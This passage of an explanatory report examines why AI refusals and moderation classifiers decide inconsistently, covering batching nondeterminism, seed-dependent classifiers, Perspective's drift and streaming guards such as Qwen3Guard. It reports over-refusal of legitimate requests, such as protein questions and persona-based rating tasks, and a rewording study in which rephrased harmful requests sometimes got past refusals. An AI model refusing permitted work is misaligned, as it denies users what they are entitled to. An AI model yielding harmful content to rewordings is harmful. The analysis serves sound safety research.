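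A separate filter would explain this. Weidener and colleagues report that 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models fell under the same reason, and they think a filter with a few standard messages may have produced them. Such a filter would repeat its decisions, including the wrong ones, however much randomness the chatbot uses. Both versions refused about a third of the questions about ordinary human proteins, though the benchmark treats those questions as legitimate research.

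A small model without such a filter can refuse harmless material inconsistently. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered a questionnaire on a sensitive subject while playing 627 different people. Over three seeds, it refused outright at least once for 107 of them, but on all three seeds for only 17. The people missing from a single run would therefore depend partly on the seed.

### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

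Replies also vary at temperature 0, where random sampling can't be the cause. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to the way servers group requests.

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

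A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every word it writes. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software splits the additions differently for large and small batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the server can add the numbers for the same request in a different order at noon than at midnight.

If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same replies, but a user can't control what other people send. Many engineers had blamed varying replies on the chip's parallel processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines shows that this doesn't affect normal text generation.

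The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two possible next words are almost equally likely. They can then change which word the model picks, and the rest of the reply continues from that word. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the next token, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

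Customers of commercial services have the same problem. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made their output repeatable (*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, 2025). Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model repeated its output consistently on all eight tasks.

Most changes in the text don't change the decision to answer or refuse, since a near-tie between "Queens" and "New York" doesn't affect whether the model should answer. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) measured changes in both text and decision at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 12% to 58% of replies were identical in a later run, but only 1.0% to 4.3% changed between refusal and non-refusal. Changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so each model's overall refusal rate alone would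 not have shown them.

Kadadekar (2026) isolated the effect of batching in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The first experiment compared the replies of three very small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) at batch sizes from 1 to 32, with temperature set to 0. Automatic scoring found that batching changed 0.51% of results on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary test questions. One reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. The others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

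A larger test on 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%. Kadadekar didn't correct these by hand, so they are probably too high. Safety prompts were no more fragile than other prompts in this test, so it did not reproduce the difference found in the first experiment. Models whose wording changed more under batching also had more changed refusals, with a correlation of 0.91. Operators can therefore use wording changes as an easy check for changed refusals, because software can count changed texts without a grader.

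The remedy is to do every addition in the same order whatever the batch size. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip, are called batch-invariant if they work this way. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had looked like flips. With the usual kernels 22 flipped again, while with batch-invariant kernels none flipped and no text changed. The 55 cases were chosen because they had already looked unstable, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often ordinary requests flip. The comparison does show that batching caused these flips, at least in three small models on one type of chip.

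Thinking Machines got a similar result with the Feynman question, as all 1,000 replies became identical. But a test load of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, using software the company had not optimized much.

Larsen's flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature 0 are not directly comparable with Kadadekar's 0.16%, because the two studies counted different things. Larsen gave each request five chances to change, used three labels, and relied on a grader that itself ran at temperature 1. Kadadekar's figure counts only the flips left after a person had thrown out most of the apparent ones. Batching does change some refusals, but in most chatbots deliberate random sampling probably changes many more.

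### Freezing the answer, voting and averaging

An operator could combine batch-invariant kernels with a fixed seed, so that the same text always gets the same random choices. This makes the reply repeatable, but not necessarily correct. In the earlier noise model, the input with a true score of 0.48 has a 34% chance of being flagged on each try. With a fixed seed, there is instead a 34% chance that the system refuses this wording every time, and otherwise it always answers. If the refusal is a mistake, the user can no longer get an answer by repeating the request.

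At temperature 0, the model always takes the more likely option. If the first word settles the decision, the model always answers a request with a 49% chance of refusal and always refuses one with a 51% chance. Repeating the same request therefore no longer changes the decision, but a trivial rewording that moves the chance of refusal from 49% to 51% reverses it.

Consistency is also poor evidence of correctness. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites studies from medicine, education and professional testing in which the two were only weakly related.

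Instead of freezing one draw, a system can take several and combine them. It can let five tries vote, or it can average five scores and compare the average with the threshold. With the threshold at 0.50 and noise of 0.05, as before, two independent decisions on the same input disagree this often:

| True score | One try | Majority of five tries | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
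| 0.45 | 27% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 0.48 | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both methods work very well on inputs that were already fairly steady, and poorly on the ones closest to the threshold. For the input at 0.48, the chance of a flag on one try is about 0.345. The chance that at least three of five tries flag it is

10(0.345)³(0.655)² + 5(0.345)⁴(0.655) + (0.345)⁵ ≈ 0.227,

and 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 is about 0.35. Averaging does better because a vote throws away how far each score was from the threshold. It divides the noise by √5, which gives 0.022, so the true score now lies 0.9 standard deviations below the threshold instead of 0.4. To get disagreement at 0.48 down to 5%, the system would need about 24 scores to average or about 35 votes. At exactly 0.50, no number is enough.

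An operator may still find averaging five scores worthwhile, because few inputs lie that close to the threshold. In the earlier example of a million posts, where 2% had true scores spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.60, two single tries disagreed on roughly 5,500 posts. If each try averaged five scores, they would disagree on about 2,500, but the classifier would have to score each post five times per try.

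Voting also makes the system's more likely decision even more likely, whether or not that decision is correct. For the input at 0.48, voting lowers the chance of a wrong refusal from 34% to 23% if the request is acceptable, but raises the chance of wrongly answering it from 66% to 77% if it is prohibited.

In Larsen's data, one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all twenty for 92.5% of requests. A majority vote of three replies matched it for 95.1%, of five for 96.3% and of ten for 97.8%. These figures slightly overstate how well small samples do, because each sample is part of the twenty replies it is compared with. They are also averages over a set of mostly stable requests, so the gain on borderline requests alone could be larger or smaller.

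*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested averaging on a grader that scored replies for flattery. The grader scored 30 replies five times each at three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a reply's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the ranking by average score had a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended ranking at all three temperatures. Because the replies came from three widely separated levels of flattery, the test provides little evidence about replies close to a decision threshold.

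Voting is awkward as well as slow for a chatbot, because the system would have to write several replies, have a grader label them, and send one that matches the majority. The grader's labels may also flip. Without some remedy, the more often a user repeats a borderline request, the more likely they are to get an answer at least once.

The figures in the table assume that the noise differs on each try. But a separate classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so running it five times and taking a vote gives the same result as running it once.

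### The same request in other words

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) started with about 65 harmful requests that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had refused, then gave each model 25 variations of each request. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variations and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. Yet GPT-4.1 partially or fully answered at least one variation for 32% of the original requests, and GPT-4o did so for 28%.

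Most requests never flipped, while a minority flipped repeatedly. If every variation had the same 5.3% chance of getting through GPT-4.1, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be 1 − 0.947²⁵, or about 74%. The actual share of requests with at least one success was less than half that.

The content of the requests mattered more than how they were reworded. Neither model complied with any request in the category that Heverin calls malware code. When asked in various ways for keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types, GPT-4o gave at least a partial answer 6.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 9.3% of the time. For one kind of criminal text, the figures were 16% and 24%. The models may have learned a clear rule for some malicious programs and vaguer ones for keyloggers and for writing connected with crime, much as Larsen suggests for copyright.

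Not all of these changes were flips in the strict sense. Some variations asked for a general description or added a safety restriction, and a model can reasonably refuse the full request but answer the milder one. With 25 tries per request, random sampling would also produce some changes even if the wording stayed the same. Heverin's numbers therefore combine the effects of rewording, milder requests and chance.

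Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, avoided the second problem by using tasks that a model has no reason to refuse. Sixteen open-weight models, run at temperature 0, judged whether one sentence follows from another, or how polite or offensive a text is. The instructions came in nine phrasings and told the model to answer as one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a person with a disability.

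Refusal rates varied widely by task, averaging 1.4% across the models for the logical task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. They varied even more by model. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests to rate offensiveness, while Qwen 2.5 32B refused none.

Personas also changed the results in some models. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused to rate offensiveness without a persona, but refused 13% of the time with one. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the model played a Black person and 4.2% when it played an able-bodied one. A rater's identity may affect the rating, but it is no reason to refuse to give one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas, because it often tested only a few models and tasks. They also found more refusals when the instructions allowed an open-ended reply, so even a minor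 instruction like "only answer with the label" can affect the decision.

The identity of the group a request is about can also affect the decision. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refuse harmful requests about some groups more readily than the same requests about others, with differences across gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion. A rule against demeaning content should protect all of these groups, so a model that refuses for one and answers for another is inconsistent, even if it decides each request the same way every time.

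Explaining the purpose of a request can make a model more likely to refuse it. The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small test in which models had to turn harmful prompts into safe ones. Adding the words "for AI safety research" increased refusals in some Claude and Gemini models. A stated purpose can be relevant when a request is dangerous, but this task was harmless with or without one. The added words probably just made the prompt resemble prompts that models learn to refuse.

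### Training for equal treatment

A developer can try to remove the effect of wording during training. Consistency training adds a penalty that grows when a model treats equivalent prompts differently. If the model refuses one wording with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, a simple penalty is

λ(*p* − *q*)²,

where λ sets how much consistency counts compared with the other aims of training. Larsen recommends penalizing inconsistent refusals in this general way. Heverin cites a related method from 2023, PTP, which disturbs prompts slightly during training and gave steadier results across random seeds, though its aim was stable training on language tasks in general.

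Training has to reward the right decision as well as apply the penalty, because the penalty alone can make repeated tries less consistent. Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.8. The penalty disappears if both move to 0, to 1 or to 0.5. At 0.5 the model treats the two wordings the same, but two tries with the same wording disagree half the time, compared with 32% before. Rewarding the right decision pushes both probabilities towards 0 or both towards 1.

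The penalty also disappears if the model treats every prompt alike. Pinneri and Louizos's guard models had a similar problem at first, drifting towards calling everything safe. *Safety for Whom?* guards against this by training on pairs that share a topic but deserve different decisions, so the model has to learn which differences matter.

Someone still has to decide which prompts are equivalent. Training a model to treat Heverin's variations as equivalent would have taught it to handle a request for a general description the same way as a request for the full details. The model would then have had to either refuse the harmless request or answer the dangerous one.

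## The same post judged by retrained or competing classifiers

Chance during training may have determined some of a separate classifier's decisions, even though it gives the same post exactly the same score every time. Suppose that two classifiers each judge the same ten posts and get eight right. Classifier A wrongly removes post 3 and misses a threat in post 9. Classifier B wrongly removes post 6 and misses the same threat. They have the same accuracy and the same mix of errors, so a company has no reason to prefer either based on this test. But its choice determines whether the author of post 3 or the author of post 6 wrongly loses a post.

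When equally accurate models disagree about individual inputs, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. If two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of posts they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is 40% for A and B, which disagree on 20%. Two classifiers that are each 99% accurate could disagree on at most 2% of posts, but toxicity classifiers are often much less accurate than that.

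### What the random seed decides

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) reports how much moderation decisions depend on chance in training. The researchers took a language model that already detected toxic text and trained it further on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. They did this 40 times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 classifiers whose error rates were close to that of a publicly available one. They then repeated the experiment with a second model and data from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and kept 16 of 20 classifiers.

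Gomez and colleagues count a decision as arbitrary if the classifiers in the group do not all agree on whether the post is toxic. They also measure how often, on average, two classifiers from the same group disagree.

| Test collection | Arbitrary, 35 ToxiGen classifiers | Two ToxiGen classifiers disagree | Arbitrary, 16 Jigsaw classifiers | Two Jigsaw classifiers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
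| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateExplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

The paper summarizes this as about 30% of posts. Like a flip rate, this measure rises with the number of tries, since a post counts if even one of 35 classifiers gives a different result. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may therefore come from there being fewer Jigsaw classifiers.

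Gomez and colleagues overstate the randomness of the arbitrary decisions when they compare them to a judge tossing a coin in 34% of cases. If two ToxiGen classifiers disagree on 8.3% of all posts, and every disagreement falls within the contested 34.2%, they disagree on about 24% of the contested posts, compared with 50% for two fair coins. That 24% corresponds to a typical split of about 30 classifiers against 5. The 8.3% is more useful to a company that has to deploy just one classifier, because it is the share of decisions that would change if the company retrained with a new seed.

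The test posts are also harder to classify than ordinary traffic. DynaHate was designed to challenge classifiers, and the best of the eight public classifiers that Gomez and colleagues compared got only 58% of it right. On a forum where most posts are plainly harmless, changing the seed would probably change far fewer decisions.

Arbitrary decisions affect some groups more than others. With the ToxiGen classifiers, about 35% of decisions on anti-LGBTQ posts were arbitrary, compared with about 30% on posts attacking women or men. With the Jigsaw classifiers, the rate for racist posts was more than twice that for posts attacking women or men. Two classifiers can therefore have the same overall accuracy even though protection depends more on the random seed for some groups than for others.

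Ambiguity in the posts may explain some of these conflicting decisions, but not all of them. Gomez and colleagues compared classifiers on two collections in which several people had labelled each post. The classifiers disagreed more on posts where people disagreed, but they also disagreed on posts that every human rater had judged the same way, so some classifiers got those posts wrong.

### Competing products

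Classifiers from different companies differ in more than their seeds. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]", some followed by a call to harm the group. They used the same phrases for all 125 groups, so any difference in how a system rated the groups had to come from their names.

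On the hateful sentences, Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.943 and Perspective gave 0.514. The gap also depended on the target. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average scores ran from 0.417 (OpenAI's moderation service) to 0.943 (Mistral's), and for sentences about Christians they ran from 0.588 to 0.970. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven averages had a standard deviation above 0.2.

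These are gaps between scores, and different scores can still lead to the same decision. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags content at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. If a sentence scores 0.50 on both, only OpenAI's service flags it. If it scores 0.65 on OpenAI's and 0.95 on Mistral's, both flag it. Perspective makes no yes-or-no decision, and its score measures toxicity in general, not hate speech.

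The general language models used different thresholds for different kinds of sentences. Fasching and Lelkes asked each model for a score and a yes-or-no judgment on whether a sentence was hate speech, then estimated the score at which the answer changed. Mistral Large's answer changed at about 0.4 for sentences about Christians, 0.5 for those about Asians and above 0.6 for those with slurs against Black people. Claude and GPT-4o called nearly every sentence with the worst slurs hate speech, regardless of the score.

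Some of the disagreement reflects different rules. For sentences like "All [slur] are great people", with slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. The slur alone was apparently enough for a high score from Claude, while the friendly sentence around it counted for more in OpenAI's service. Either policy could be defensible, and an operator who chooses one of these products also chooses its policy, perhaps without knowing it. The study can't show which system is closer to human opinion, though the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, says they are now comparing the results with people's judgments.

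Chatbots also differ in what they will answer. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models in 13 languages. They reached the online models through connections in up to 12 countries and collected more than 700,000 replies. They counted outright refusals as "hard" moderation, and evasions, heavy disclaimers and partial or false answers as "soft" moderation. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated the largest share of its replies (38%) and GPT-4.1 the smallest (21%). Soft moderation affected 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% in Zulu. A DeepSeek model showed soft moderation about 15% more often, in relative terms, when run on the researchers' own servers than when used through the company's service.

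Lipphardt and colleagues did not repeat their questions, so sampling may explain any single difference between two replies. Over hundreds of thousands of replies this noise mostly averages out, so the gap between languages is more reliable than the narrower comparisons. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements 74% more often over an Indian connection than over a Brazilian one, but that result comes from at most 20 statements in each language.

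The overall level of soft moderation is less certain, because the measured rate varied by grader. A classifier the team trained for the purpose found soft moderation in 54% of replies, while Gemini and ChatGPT found it in 16% and 17%. Two people who checked more than 12,000 labels judged the team's classifier right in 91% of cases. But the classifier also counted as soft moderation a reply that openly disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people, which others might call a direct answer.

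### When an update changes what a threshold means

Churn between an old model and its successor makes improvements harder to verify. This is partly why Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues at Google defined the measure in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). In the earlier example, where accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, developers can establish the improvement by labelling 10 of the changed cases if only 1% of decisions change. If 19% change, they have to label almost 1,000.

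*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* found that the inputs on which equally good models disagree often include most of those that flip in a later update. A moderation team could therefore train a few extra classifiers with different seeds before an update and watch the posts on which they disagree.

It can also train the new model to stay close to the old one. In one method from Cormier and colleagues, the correct label is +1 or −1 and the old model's score *f* lies on the same scale. Where the old model was right, the new one trains towards

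α*f* + (1 − α)*y*,

where *y* is the correct label and α sets how strongly the old model counts. If the old model gave a correct but hesitant 0.2 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.6. Where the old model was wrong, the target keeps the correct sign but is usually smaller, so the correction is gentler. A high α reduces churn, but it also makes the new model slower to take up real improvements. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* shows that a related method, which uses the old model as a teacher, is equivalent to setting an explicit limit on churn.

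Outside developers who use a classifier run by another company control none of this. Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, is a free service that scores short texts for toxicity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained it without letting users stay on a fixed version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

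Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on a public collection of about 100,000 sentences. Its makers had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020 and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences again in February 2023:

| Perspective score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
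|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A forum that hid everything that scored 0.75 or higher would have hidden a quarter of these sentences in 2020 but only about 5% in 2023. To hide a quarter again, it would have had to lower the threshold to about 0.50, and some of the hidden sentences would still have been different from those hidden in 2020.

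Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the opening of each sentence separately. At a threshold of 0.5, the number labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so roughly one decision in ten flipped.

Part of the fall comes from how the sentences were chosen. Some were in the top quarter only because the old version had scored them too high, and almost any retrained version would tend to score those lower. Ordinary posts might have shifted less. Some flips were probably corrections, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective to fix known faults, and an early version had scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

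Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, falling demand for a standalone tool and Jigsaw's move to other problems. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the Discourse forum software discuss replacing Perspective with general language models.

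A threshold set for Perspective doesn't carry over to another system's scale. Until Perspective closes, an operator can score a sample of the forum's posts with both systems and choose a new threshold that flags the same share. This keeps the workload steady, but individual decisions can still change. If each system flags 5% of posts, the two can disagree on as many as 10%. After the closure, the best substitute for scoring posts with Perspective will be an archive released by Hartmann and colleagues, which contains its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. They warn that replacements such as OpenAI's moderation service may drift too.

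### Is it unfair if a seed decides?

Gomez and colleagues argue that it is, even when the decision happens to be correct. They start from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties, which allows restrictions on speech only if the law provides for them and they are necessary. A random seed has no connection to any rule about speech. The person affected also can't discover that the seed played a role, because this shows up only when someone compares several trained models. They acknowledge that the treaty directly binds only states, not companies, and use it as a general standard of fairness.

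In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, which is mainly about hiring and lending, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions become harmful when many employers use the same system and its quirks exclude the same person everywhere. They conclude that a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody unless some other right is involved. A trained classifier applies a fixed rule, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of following no rule. The rule may serve the employer's own aims badly, but employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently.

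The two positions are closer on moderation than they look. Creel and Hellman consider whether people who rely on published criteria have a right to decisions that follow them. They are unsure about job advertisements, but the case seems stronger for a platform that publishes rules, asks users to obey them and cites them when it removes posts. It is strongest for posts that human raters judged unanimously, since the rule was clear and the classifier's decision went against it because of the random seed. Where people disagree, any procedure will settle some cases arbitrarily.

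The remedies conflict more sharply. Fasching and Lelkes want the industry to agree on standards so that the same post is treated the same way everywhere. Creel and Hellman would rather make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness. If every forum used Perspective, someone whose dialect it misread would have trouble on all of them. If the forums move to different systems in 2027, their decisions will be less consistent, but fewer people will face the same mistake everywhere. If most of them move to the same language model, some people will again face the same mistake on most forums, though not the same people Perspective misjudged.

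### Classifiers that abstain

A company can use disagreement between classifiers as a warning. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024) train about 101 models, each on a different random resample of the training data, and let them vote. The system decides only if the models agree strongly enough and otherwise abstains, because a vote of 51 to 50 would probably go the other way with a new set of models.

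Cooper and colleagues measure agreement by self-consistency, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, give the same answer. If *B*₀ of *B* models vote no and *B*₁ vote yes, it is

1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

If 101 models split 51 to 50 on a post, the chance that two of them picked at random agree is about 0.50. With a 90 to 11 split, it is 0.80, so an operator who requires at least 0.80 needs at least 90 models to agree.

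Cooper and colleagues tested the method on tables of personal data, such as criminal records used to predict reoffending, not on posts. In the reoffending data, nearly a quarter of the people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their outcomes were close to a coin toss. Abstaining made the remaining decisions more consistent and more accurate, probably in part because it set the hardest cases aside. The method can't detect cases where the models agree on a wrong answer.

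When a moderation system abstains on a post, the post still has to be either visible or hidden while it waits for review. If it stays up by default, a real threat can remain online, and if it is hidden, an acceptable post disappears until someone reviews it. Suppose that a platform receives a million posts a day and its classifiers abstain on 2%. At one minute per post, human reviewers would need about 333 hours a day to clear them. A slower and more accurate model could review some of these posts, but it would have unstable cases of its own.

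If classifiers disagree more often about posts that concern LGBTQ people, as in the experiments by Gomez and colleagues, those posts will also wait in the review queue more often. Retraining the whole group of models would still move some posts into or out of the queue, because their level of agreement was close to the one required. That is a smaller problem than posts switching between removed and published, provided that someone reviews the queue.

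## Judging an answer as it is written, in Qwen3Guard and Anthropic's classifiers

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying each word almost as soon as the model produces it, so a filter on those answers often has to decide while the user is reading. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe the tradeoff for operators. Holding the answer back until the filter has checked all of it makes the user wait, but displaying it at once means the user may see harmful text before the filter decides.

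A streaming guard scores the unfinished answer again at every token and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold. A long answer therefore gives the guard thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to stop the answer.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and that its errors are independent. A harmless answer of *N* tokens survives only if every token passes, so the chance that the guard stops it is

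1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*.

The chance of wrongly stopping a harmless answer is then 2% for 200 tokens, 18% for 2,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. To stop only one in a thousand harmless 2,000-token answers, the guard could make at most about one error per two million tokens.

Debouncing, where the guard stops an answer only after two flagged tokens in a row, seems to solve the problem. A given pair then causes a false stop with probability 0.0001², or one in 100 million. A 2,000-token answer has 1,999 such pairs, so the chance of a false stop falls from 18% to about 0.002%.

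The actual gain is much smaller because errors cluster. The guard scores neighbouring tokens from almost the same text, so whatever caused an error at one token is usually still present at the next. In the table below, the guard still flags one harmless token in 10,000 overall, but an error at one token makes an error at the next more likely.

| Chance that the token after an error is also an error | 2,000-token answers stopped by one flag | Stopped by two flags in a row |
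|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 18% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

When errors clump together, the same number falls on fewer answers, which helps the simple rule. But clumping removes nearly all the benefit of waiting for a second flag.

Measurements suggest that flags persist. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reads the internal state of the chatbot it protects. Its simplest version scores each token without using earlier scores. Even so, 60% to 69% of the test items it flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5. Many of those items were harmful, so the figure doesn't measure how long mistaken flags last.

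Keywords are one likely cause of mistaken flags that last. A two-token rule can't do much about these flags, because the word stays in the text. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops an answer at the word "overdose" although the answer is about preventing overdoses. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. Two existing guards, including the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, tended to stop before that point, which they attribute to the guards overreacting to individual words.

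### Qwen3Guard's two-token rule

Qwen3Guard is a family of free guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions, each in three sizes. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or answer and writes a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream gives a verdict at every token of the answer, without rereading earlier tokens.

Both versions label content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Content is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's rules. To find controversial examples, the team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by changing the proportion of safe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked an item as controversial if the strict and lenient verdicts differed. This method identifies borderline inputs in much the same way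 as checking where retrained classifiers disagree.

An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and the better choice depends on the operator's rules. On one collection of prompts with strict labels, the middle-sized Gen model got an F1 score of 90.8 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On another collection with more permissive labels, it got 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items that the model flags.

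The streaming version flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. The team calls this debouncing and says it prevents spurious flags. This should cause the guard to miss little extra harm, because it is trained to keep flagging tokens once harm has begun, so a correctly flagged token should usually be followed by another. To label the training data, the team had several language models continue each partial answer. It then looked for the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be harmful already. The team gave that token and every later one the label of the whole answer.

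Reading only part of the answer makes the guard slightly less accurate. These are average F1 scores on collections of answers:

| Model size (parameters) | English, whole answer | English, streaming | Chinese, whole answer | Chinese, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 84.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 85.0 |

The streaming version scores two or three points lower. All the averages are somewhat inflated because the team used whichever mode did better on each dataset.

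The loss doesn't seem to come from stopping more harmless answers. *PGuard* tests the largest Qwen3Guard models, in strict mode, on ordinary material. The streaming version flagged 0.12% of answers in a collection of simple instructions and 1.94% in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The version that reads whole answers flagged more, 0.46% and 3.94%. So checking every token doesn't have to produce more false alarms than checking once, if the guard flags tokens sparingly enough.

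The evidence about timing is weaker than it looks. In about 86% of 813 harmful answers, the first flag fell inside the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one. But Kavumba and colleagues point out that in 91% of these answers, the marked sentence is the first sentence of the answer. A guard that flagged the first sentence of every answer would therefore score higher.

### Anthropic's sixteen-token average

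Anthropic averages scores so that one stray score doesn't stop an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the chatbot's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that the chatbot's layers compute at each token. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

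At token *t*, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a raw score *z*ₜ. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, a score of 4 to about 98%, and a score of −4 to about 2%. During training, Cunningham and colleagues replaced each raw score with the mean of the last 16:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10. On its own, the score of 10 would mean near certainty of harm. But the mean of all 16 scores is (10 − 60)/16, or about −3.1, which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm.

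The deployed system uses an exponential moving average instead:

*m*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁,

where α sets how much the newest score counts. The influence of older scores fades gradually, and the system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16. Cunningham and colleagues chose it for convenience and did not try it in training.

Smoothing alone doesn't solve a problem with the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the paragraph would appear once as harmful and once as harmless, and the probe would learn to score it at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token by

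*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z̄*),

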